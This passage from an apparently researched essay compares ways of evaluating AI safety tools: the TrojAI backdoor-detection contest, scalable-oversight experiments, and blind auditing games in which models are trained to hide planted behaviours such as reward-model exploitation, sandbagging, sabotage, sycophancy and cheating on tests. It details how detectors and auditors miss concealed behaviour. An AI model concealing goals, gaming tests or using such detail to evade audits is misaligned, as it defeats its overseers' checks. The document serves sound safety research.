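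Other researchers have become more ambitious. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was convinced by the early evidence for superposition but now argues, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread it. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe briefly. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but regrets that nobody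 outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for those companies' unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, autoencoders disappointed people partly because they were built to untangle something that wasn't tangled, and their record is poor evidence about mechanistic interpretability in general. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Lakatos thought critics should allow for this sort of recovery, and a funder who had stopped funding the work in 2025 might have prevented it.

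### Four claims inside the dispute

These writers argue about at least four things, and a contest could help with some of them more than others.

| Claim in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What a score could show |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools find more hidden behaviour today | Performance | Which teams find more in the models tested |
| Which tools will still work on models that conceal more | Prospects | How quickly each tool gets worse as concealment increases |
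| Whether understanding has value beyond detection | Goals | Whether an explanation leads to correct predictions |
| How much assurance is enough | Mostly goals | An upper limit on how often a tool misses |

The claim about today's tools is the easiest to test. Each side can cite a case that suits it, such as the steering of Sonnet 4.5 or the confused Gemini model, so the tools should all be tried on the same models. Researchers have begun to do this. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that auditing agents with a new white-box tool outperformed baselines.

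If Nanda is right that safety needs several layers, though, the ranking of methods matters less than how much their findings overlap. In the earlier example of 20 planted faults, the team that read activations won, but the team that asked questions found two faults that the winners had missed. A developer who kept only the winning method would miss those two faults. An organiser should therefore publish which faults each team found, as well as how many.

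Whether a tool will keep working on future models is harder to test, because those models don't exist yet. Some people expect black-box methods to fail first. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought it reasonably likely that the most worrying models will reason in an internal form that nobody can read. Another replied that this form may still be partly interpretable. White-box tools could fail too, if a model learned to represent its intentions in ways the tools don't detect.

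Black-box testers have similar doubts about their own work. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives these tests second priority, after research on how scheming might arise, because the tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

An organiser could get some evidence by training models to conceal a planted behaviour to different degrees. Suppose there are 100 models at each level, and the two teams find the behaviour in this many of them:

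| Concealment | Asking questions | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 90 | 60 |
| Moderate | 70 | 58 |
| Strong | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 200 | 173 |

The team that asks questions wins overall, but reading activations is the better choice for anyone who expects future models to resemble those in the third row. A single total would not show this. The trend could still be misleading, because a model that learned to conceal things by itself might do it differently from one that an organiser trained to conceal them.

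People who disagree about the value of understanding models mostly disagree about goals. testingthewaters quotes an early statement of purpose from 2021 expressing the hope that reverse-engineering would help people anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built. Amodei adds uses that have little to do with catching deceit, such as explaining mortgage decisions where the law requires it, or learning biology from models that predict proteins. Counting the planted behaviours a method finds doesn't measure any of these benefits. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then judged against black-box baselines that skip it. In that case, the research that survives will be whatever beat the baseline, even if it explained nothing. Bourlard and his colleagues made much the same complaint about speech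 recognition.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a partial answer, which is to test understanding by the predictions that follow from it. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives should be able to find a very small change to the prompt that stops the deception. Someone who claims that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests should be able to stop the refusals by removing that direction. An organiser could score either kind of prediction, which would separate real explanations from ones that only sound right. People would still have to decide how much they value a real explanation.

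Black-box researchers also have goals besides detection. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* wanted to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and doubted that anything except its behaviour would persuade them. The commenter also wanted ways to use a model safely even when its developers know it schemes. A team could win every round of a detection contest without making progress on safe use.

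The remaining disagreement is over how much assurance is enough. A test can establish some of the facts. If a tool misses a share p of hidden behaviours, its chance of catching all of them in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, an organiser needs 29 trials without a miss. That rises to 299 trials for a miss rate below 1% and about 3,000 for one below 0.1%. Few organisers could afford to train 3,000 suitable models. Even a perfect record would be evidence only about behaviours like those in the test.

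Mechanistic interpretability once seemed to offer a way to avoid this arithmetic, because someone who understood the whole model would not need to sample its behaviour. A reader suggested to Nanda that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which would have to contain any deception. Another reader replied that, to their knowledge, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. Nanda doubted that "understanding 99.9%" would mean much under current definitions, and thought a superintelligent system might well hide something in the part people believed they understood.

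Two people who agree on every score can still disagree about whether to release a model, because how low the miss rate should be depends on what an undetected model could do and on the alternatives to using it. A company that uses a model to summarise meetings can accept a miss rate that would be reckless for a company that uses one to run a power grid.

### Two other disputes in alignment

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. One proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers to a judge who knows less than they do. A simpler alternative is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Supporters of debate hope an opponent will expose false arguments.

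This dispute suits a common task much better, because both sides want the judge to reach the right answer, and researchers can use questions whose answers they know. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker language models as judges. When the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a passage the judges couldn't. The results of that second comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nobody had extra information.

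Researchers can also vary how much weaker the judge is than the AI it oversees. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured ability on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. They estimated that with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time in a game where the overseer had to spot a backdoor in computer code. Scores like these are evidence about how well oversight might work in the future as well as how well it works now, although people will need oversight most for questions whose answers nobody knows.

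Agent foundations is at the other extreme. Its researchers want a mathematical theory of what it means to have beliefs and goals before anyone relies on very powerful AI. One problem they study is how a program should reason about a world that contains the program itself. The field was centred for many years on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

Comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* show how far apart the two sides are. One commenter complained that much of the safety field no longer aspires to solve misalignment and makes only marginal improvements. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. A detection contest would not impress the first commenter, who could win it without understanding intelligence any better. The second would be just as unimpressed by a contest to prove theorems about idealised agents,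 because they could accept every proof and still doubt that any of them made a real system safer.

DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but recommends they look for an objective test after a few weeks. The first commenter thinks this kind of planning steers people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. If agent foundations researchers can't predict this for their theories either, nobody can write the task definition for a contest, because it would have to state in advance what a successful theory should do.

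## A NIST-run contest to detect planted backdoors

A task definition for finding backdoors is much easier to write. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an AI model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but classifies anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would miss this unless somebody happened to try the patch. The organiser trains some models with a backdoor and some without, so it knows the correct answer for each model.

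The TrojAI programme is the closest safety research has come to the old NIST model. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. It paid four teams, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, to build backdoor detectors. NIST, which had scored the speech tests of the 1980s, ran the contest with three other laboratories.

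### Hidden models and sealed software

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the rounds. Each round used one kind of model. The first rounds used models that label pictures, and later ones used models that classify text, find objects in photographs, play simple games or detect malware. Rounds with large language models followed in 2024. The testers trained 19,264 models in all, about half of them with a backdoor.

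For each round, NIST published some of the models with labels so that teams could build their detectors, and withheld a test set for scoring. Teams could submit about every twelve hours, so in most rounds NIST also withheld a holdout set to check whether they had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

This was a sequestered evaluation. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software needed to run it, and uploaded the file. NIST ran it on a machine cut off from the internet, and the detector returned the probability that each model had a backdoor. NIST didn't send the test models to the teams because people could then have examined them by hand, and the programme wanted an automatic tool for someone who buys a finished model. This took a lot of software engineering, because research code tends not to run without its author's help.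 NIST had to set up a separate server where teams could find out why their containers crashed.

The results went on a public leaderboard. Teams outside the programme could also enter, but fewer did than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

### Why the programme used two scores

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Let y be 1 if a model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the detector's probability. Over N models,

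cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Lower scores are better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and in the early rounds a team had to score below half of that to "beat" the round.

The other score is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every backdoored model is paired with every clean one, this is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the backdoored model the higher probability. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

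Suppose two detectors each examine two backdoored models and two clean ones.

| | Answers for backdoored models | Answers for clean models | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.02 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Detector Q | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

P scores both backdoored models above both clean ones, but its cross-entropy is worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time, almost entirely because it gave one clean model a 97% chance of being backdoored. Q ranks a clean model above a backdoored one but makes no error that large, so its cross-entropy is better than P's. The ROC-AUC is useful to a researcher because it shows that P detects a real difference, and that a threshold of 0.975 would sort these four models perfectly. For a buyer with a single model to check, the useful score is the cross-entropy, which shows that P's probabilities are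 unreliable.

In the contest's August 2020 round, one entry from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times as bad as answering 0.5 every time. Teams learned to cap their answers so that a confident mistake would be penalised less, and these adjustments took a good deal of time that they could have spent finding backdoors. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main score for detection but kept reporting cross-entropy. The choice of score could change the winner. In February 2021, Purdue University's entry led SRI's on cross-entropy, where lower is better, by 0.32 to 0.34, but SRI's led on ROC-AUC by 0.93 to 0.90.

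### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams tried many ideas and ended up with two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. One program calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A second program learns from the labelled models which patterns tend to accompany a backdoor. The method is fast. ICSI's version processed a whole round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. But it produces only a probability, so a developer told that their model is 90% likely to have a backdoor gets no specific evidence to check.

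Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. Suppose a model reads road signs. The program pastes a small random patch onto many pictures of stop signs, then repeatedly adjusts the patch to bring the model closer to calling them all speed limit signs. If a small patch fools the model on nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor, and the inspector can look at the patch. The search is slow because the program must try many combinations of objects and wrong answers. In one object detection round, existing programs would have taken 50 hours per model on average, and the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's team cut this to a few hundred seconds, mainly by dropping unpromising candidates early.

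Weight analysis had an early success in an academic contest. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organised the contest in 2022 and describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). Seventy teams entered, and the models were small networks that classify images. The best of three published detectors had a ROC-AUC of about 0.74, while the winning team reached 0.9998, largely by using simple summary statistics for each layer. In the final round, contestants faced backdoors that another contestant had designed to escape detection. The best published detector scored 0.60, and two teams scored 1. A backdoor that gets past every known detector may therefore be easy to find with a new one, at least in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

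That contest also had a faulty scoring rule. In the track for evading detection, the rule rewarded contestants for lowering the ROC-AUC of the organisers' detectors, even below 0.5. But a detector that scores well below 0.5 is still useful, because its owner can reverse its answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own entries after allowing for this.

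### How the approaches compared as models grew

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models got larger. The table gives the best ROC-AUC they report for each approach in four rounds.

| Round | Labelled models for practice | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
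| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | none reported | 1.00 |

Model size is a plausible explanation for the change. In a large network, a backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. ICSI's researchers found that their scores fell as models grew when the data and trigger type were held fixed, though they warned that networks of different designs are not strictly comparable.

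The February 2023 round also mixed more datasets and designs than the August 2022 round, so there was less of a uniform pattern to learn. The organisers deliberately published fewer labelled models as the programme went on, because a real buyer would have few or none. Weight analysis learns from labelled models, whereas trigger inversion typically doesn't need them. The organisers' choice was reasonable, but it is hard to say how much of trigger inversion's lead came from it and how much from the size of the models.

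The researchers who built weight-analysis detectors seem to have accepted the result. Their chapter of the final report lists very large models among the method's limits, and one team suggests using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm any suspicion. The dispute is close to settled, in the sense that the losing side seems to agree. It was also fairly easy to settle, because SRI built detectors of both kinds and nobody's view of the field's purpose depended on which did better.

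The testers also fed the outputs of several detectors into one program that made the final decision. In the rounds they analysed, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than any combination from a single team. This supports Neel Nanda's argument for several layers of defence.

### Where interpretability and black-box methods fit

The contest between weight analysis and trigger inversion only partly matches the one between interpretability and black-box methods. Weight analysis is a white-box method, but it flags a model because its weights resemble those of models known to have backdoors, without explaining what the model is doing.

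Trigger inversion looks for an input that makes the model misbehave, but it is usually not a black-box method. Most versions use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and a program normally needs the model's weights to calculate them. Some versions also look for the individual neurons that switch the model to the wrong answer.

Purdue's BAIT, which won both language model rounds, was closer to a true black-box method. It looks for the text that a backdoor would force the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the possible first word of that text, after several unrelated prompts, and checks whether the model keeps giving the same continuation with suspiciously high confidence. This requires only the model's next-word probabilities. The team also tested BAIT on three OpenAI models whose weights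 they could not see.

Supporters of black-box methods could therefore claim BAIT as a success, and supporters of white-box access could claim the gradient-based detectors. Neither success would show that understanding how a model works is useful, which is what mechanistic interpretability researchers most want to establish.

### What the scores left out

*Results*, a page of NIST's documentation, warns that the "TrojAI leaderboard results do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality." The scores applied only to the dataset in question. The main table also slightly overstated the teams' performance, because it showed only each team's best submission by cross-entropy.

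The testers spent much of the programme checking how far the scores could be trusted, starting with overfitting. Detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, as one would expect. But they did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had inferred the answers from repeated submissions.

Hiding the data could not stop a detector from relying on the quirks of a particular round. The testers ran detectors from three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. An entry from the Arm team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Purdue's later entries did better on other rounds than its earlier ones, which the testers counted as a success for the programme. Moving from images to language was harder.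 The general approach might carry over, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it to each new kind of model.

In most of the first ten rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors also wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models as backdoored. One possible reason was that these models had "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary training data that work rather like a trigger. For instance, a model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on.

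If natural trojans were as strong as planted ones, the contest's labels of "clean" and "backdoored" would be in doubt. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory checked this for the September 2022 round by searching clean models for small patches that caused errors. They found some, but these were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. The researchers concluded that the labels were still fair.

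That protects the contest, but a buyer may want to know more than whether somebody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could build a football pitch on its base so that the model labels the base a school. A detector that flagged this model would lose points, because nobody had tampered with it. The score measures how well a detector finds tampering, and only indirectly whether a model is safe to rely on.

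In the language model round of April 2024, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. The test set had only 12 models, but the scores were very unlikely to be luck. If half of the models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts. However, every trigger in the official backdoored models worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

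The same experiment on an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a passage, lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. So less reliable backdoors don't defeat detectors in general, and 12 models is a small sample. Still, the official round was too easy to rank the four detectors. Their perfect scores gave no reason to prefer one over another, though some were far more dependable than others.

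Reese and colleagues do not treat the perfect scores as a solution. They write that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be subtler, such as abstract concepts. The programme used models with at most nine billion parameters and did not test advanced reasoning models or agents.

Removing a backdoor was also difficult. In the last year, teams in some rounds had to repair models. A team's score was the share of the backdoor's success it had eliminated multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary ability that was left. A repair that cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. In a language model round in late 2024, the leading entry scored 0.52.

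### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

The Software Engineering Institute also tried two interpretability tools on models made for the programme, outside the contest itself.

Linear probes were good at telling inputs that set off a backdoor from inputs that didn't. The researchers trained a probe after each layer of 40 language models. The best layer's probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and an average of 0.935. Performance usually levelled off by about the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal was present early in the computation. How well a probe worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the backdoored model.

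These figures aren't comparable with the contest scores. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples that contained the trigger, whereas a team in the contest had to examine a model without knowing the trigger or whether there was one. Such a probe could help someone study a known backdoor or watch for it while the model is in use.

The sparse autoencoders were less successful. The researchers trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, many of which seemed to stand for recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music. In several layers, "playfully" had a larger effect on which features were active in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But "talkative", an unrelated word used as a control, had a similar effect, so the researchers could not conclude that the autoencoders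 had found the backdoor.

Google DeepMind's team had also found that probes worked and autoencoders gave disappointing results. The evidence here is weaker, because the autoencoder experiment covered only one pair of models and the two tools had different tasks. The probes learned from examples labelled to show when the backdoor was active, while the autoencoders had to find it among everything else in ordinary text. The researchers suggest giving the autoencoders more information about the backdoor during training, which would make the comparison fairer but take it further from the contest's original problem.

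## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

A detector in the TrojAI contest only had to estimate how likely it was that a model had a backdoor. An auditing game is more open-ended. One group, usually called the red team, makes a model organism by training a model to have a particular unwanted behaviour, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to identify it. Researchers can also use such games to compare tools by their uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it.

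### Four teams and a hidden objective

Many later games follow one that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that imitates human raters by scoring the chatbot's answers. It imitates them imperfectly, so a chatbot can earn high scores for things people don't want. The red team trained a model to exploit known errors of this kind and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often.

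Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies through an API. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast this team with a successful one that had both the model's weights and its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to having samples of the training data, and notes that the team without data failed.

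This result does not establish that interpretability helped, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data. Access to the data is especially likely to help, since someone who reads it may find the planted behaviour without ever looking at an activation. To separate the two effects, an organiser would need several teams with weights but no data, and several with data but no weights. Having several of each matters because the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only API access.

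In a cleaner comparison by Goyal and colleagues, the value of white-box access depended on what the auditor was looking for. They trained small neural networks as auditors, and varied the auditor's access, number of queries and size separately. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the activations of one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language models, but further layers added little.

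Auditing games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't play again and few people have the skills to play. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave Marks's model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

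Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to the agent winning the game. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game provided, because researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which investigators had a wide choice of methods but could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless.

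### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods on narrower secrets. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. Some of the models knew a secret word and gave hints about it. Another followed instructions written in code, and others assumed the user was a woman, or a man, and answered accordingly. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and it guessed the secret with and without each method.

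The best black-box methods had the model continue a text someone else had started. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model writes the rest. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and its training to keep the secret may not apply there.

The white-box methods included the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the model into the words the model seems closest to predicting at that point, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate concepts. The table gives the results when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

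| What the model hid | Prefilling and user sampling | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| A coded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than no tool, worse than prefilling |
| The user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than no tool, worse than prefilling |
| A secret word | Little help | Little help |

The secret word became easier to find when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. The interpretability tools raised the auditor's success rate on ordinary questions in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the tools were less useful on direct questions because a model may refuse these without using its secret, in which case its activations contain no trace of it.

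These rankings depend on how the researchers made the models. In an earlier draft, the white-box methods looked far better at finding the secret word. Nearly all the training examples were about the secret, which biased the model's activations towards it. When the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, the white-box advantage disappeared. Anyone who relied on the draft would have credited interpretability with a success that was a side effect of the training data.

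The auditor scored over 90% on the user's gender, but it knew that the secret was a gender and could have got half the answers right by guessing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the same kind of model without giving such a hint. Model diffing means searching automatically for differences between two models, such as a model before and after an update. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 messages that real people had sent to chatbots, and compared two ways of searching the replies for differences.

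The simple baseline uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method passes the replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that occur more often in one model's replies. Neither method needs the weights of the models being compared, so this test, unlike the auditing games above, compares an interpretability tool with a simple alternative that has equal access.

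The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that one model gave risky financial advice and that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The baseline's descriptions were usually more helpful. For example, it described how the new version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method found more of the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. Only the baseline detected that the replies of the model with the risky advice had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 496.

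Neither method detected that a model assumed its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 messages gave the model an occasion to reveal this assumption, and that it seldom did so even then. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption. They also warn that their scores cover only the differences a method reports, so they don't measure how many it missed.

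### A benchmark of 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested many more tools with investigators who had no hint of what to look for. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety. A fourth cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect.

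The researchers made four models with each behaviour, 56 in all. They trained two of the four on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other two on invented documents that described it, such as reports of tests in which it had appeared. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder form of this training for one model in each pair and a stronger form for the other. Without this last step, models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents to about 51%.

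The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on each target model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

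Some of the extra tools were black-box, such as prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. Another tool was a set of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that Anthropic had built earlier. Three of the black-box tools also came in a scaffolded form, in which other software helped the investigator use them. With scaffolded text completion, for example, a helper model writes 20 or 100 openings, the target model continues them all, and the investigator reads the results.

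The white-box tools were the logit lens, two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a list of features, the concepts that seemed to be active in the model, each with a short label. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the list included features related to AI governance and regulation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Its answers are easier to read than a list of features, but they can be vague or wrong.

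| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. The next table shows how many percentage points the five tools added, on average, to the success rate of chat alone.

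| | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Trained on conversations | About 0 | −3.8 |

These four numbers average about zero, so on the whole neither the white-box tools nor the black-box tools without scaffolding changed the investigator's performance much. One white-box tool, steering towards honesty, made it much worse. The other four white-box tools average about 38–39%, slightly better than chat alone.

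The success of the best black-box tool also depended on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations, where chat alone did almost as well. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool matches the format of the documents. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may well write another one when asked to continue a text. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

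Some tools also helped with one behaviour but not another. On the easiest version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, which are both white-box tools. It succeeded in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling revealed that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who mentioned that they worked at Anthropic.

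Petri was below average overall but good at finding models that gave in to users who were wrong. The investigator identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs when it had Petri's conversations, compared with 17 when it had chat alone.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the full investigation was expensive, so while developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each one without an investigator. They ran the tool on a model and had another language model judge whether the output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

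In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. With prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it uses the tools on the investigator's behalf.

A noisy tool could also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. Investigators that read Petri's summaries tested the target model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of the investigators with summaries used their tests to check ideas from Petri.

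In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheated at programming problems, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The same thing happened with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of a model that grew peppier during a conversation described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy.

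The gap matters for anyone who wants to settle the dispute over interpretability with a score. Testing a tool's output shows whether the information is there, while testing the tool with an investigator shows whether that particular investigator can use it. An interpretability researcher could accept a poor result on the second test and reasonably blame the investigator, but a company that has to audit a model soon would still want to know which tool works with the investigators it has.

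### Why the black-box tools came out ahead

Scaffolding accounts for most of the lead. Text completion had a success rate of about 35% without a helper and 58.0% with one, although access to the model was the same. The differences between black-box and white-box tools with similar levels of support were all smaller.

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the white-box tools some support, passing the autoencoder's features and the oracle's answers through several stages of filtering developed by trial and error. But the autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens each returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, whatever the investigator suspected. The scaffolded black-box tools accepted a hint, such as a topic, and produced up to 100 new tests based on it. If a model misbehaves only when someone brings up AI legislation, general prompts may never activate the relevant part of the model.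 A fairer comparison would let the investigator choose the prompts for the white-box tools as well, perhaps with a helper model to write them.

The investigator's skill probably mattered as well. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit of five versions of an Anthropic model. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, though not to hide it. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and average scores clearly pointed to only one of the saboteurs. A researcher who usually does this job in Anthropic's real audits then read some of the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's transcripts had contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging the scores obscured it. An experienced person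 might also get more from a list of autoencoder features than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

The scores also call for caution, because each tool's 896 runs covered only 14 behaviours. If a tool went from never finding one behaviour to always finding it in all four versions, its overall score would rise by about seven points. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points is therefore equivalent to about three behaviours, and the white-box gain on the easiest models to about one. The researchers had also adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confession. Those 12 included the model that opposed AI regulation, which is the paper's example of a success for sparse autoencoders, so the white-box gain may be partly due to tuning.

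All the models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark couldn't penalise an investigator for false alarms on models without one. Ten guesses per run is also generous, especially for behaviours such as flattery that an investigator might guess without evidence from the model.

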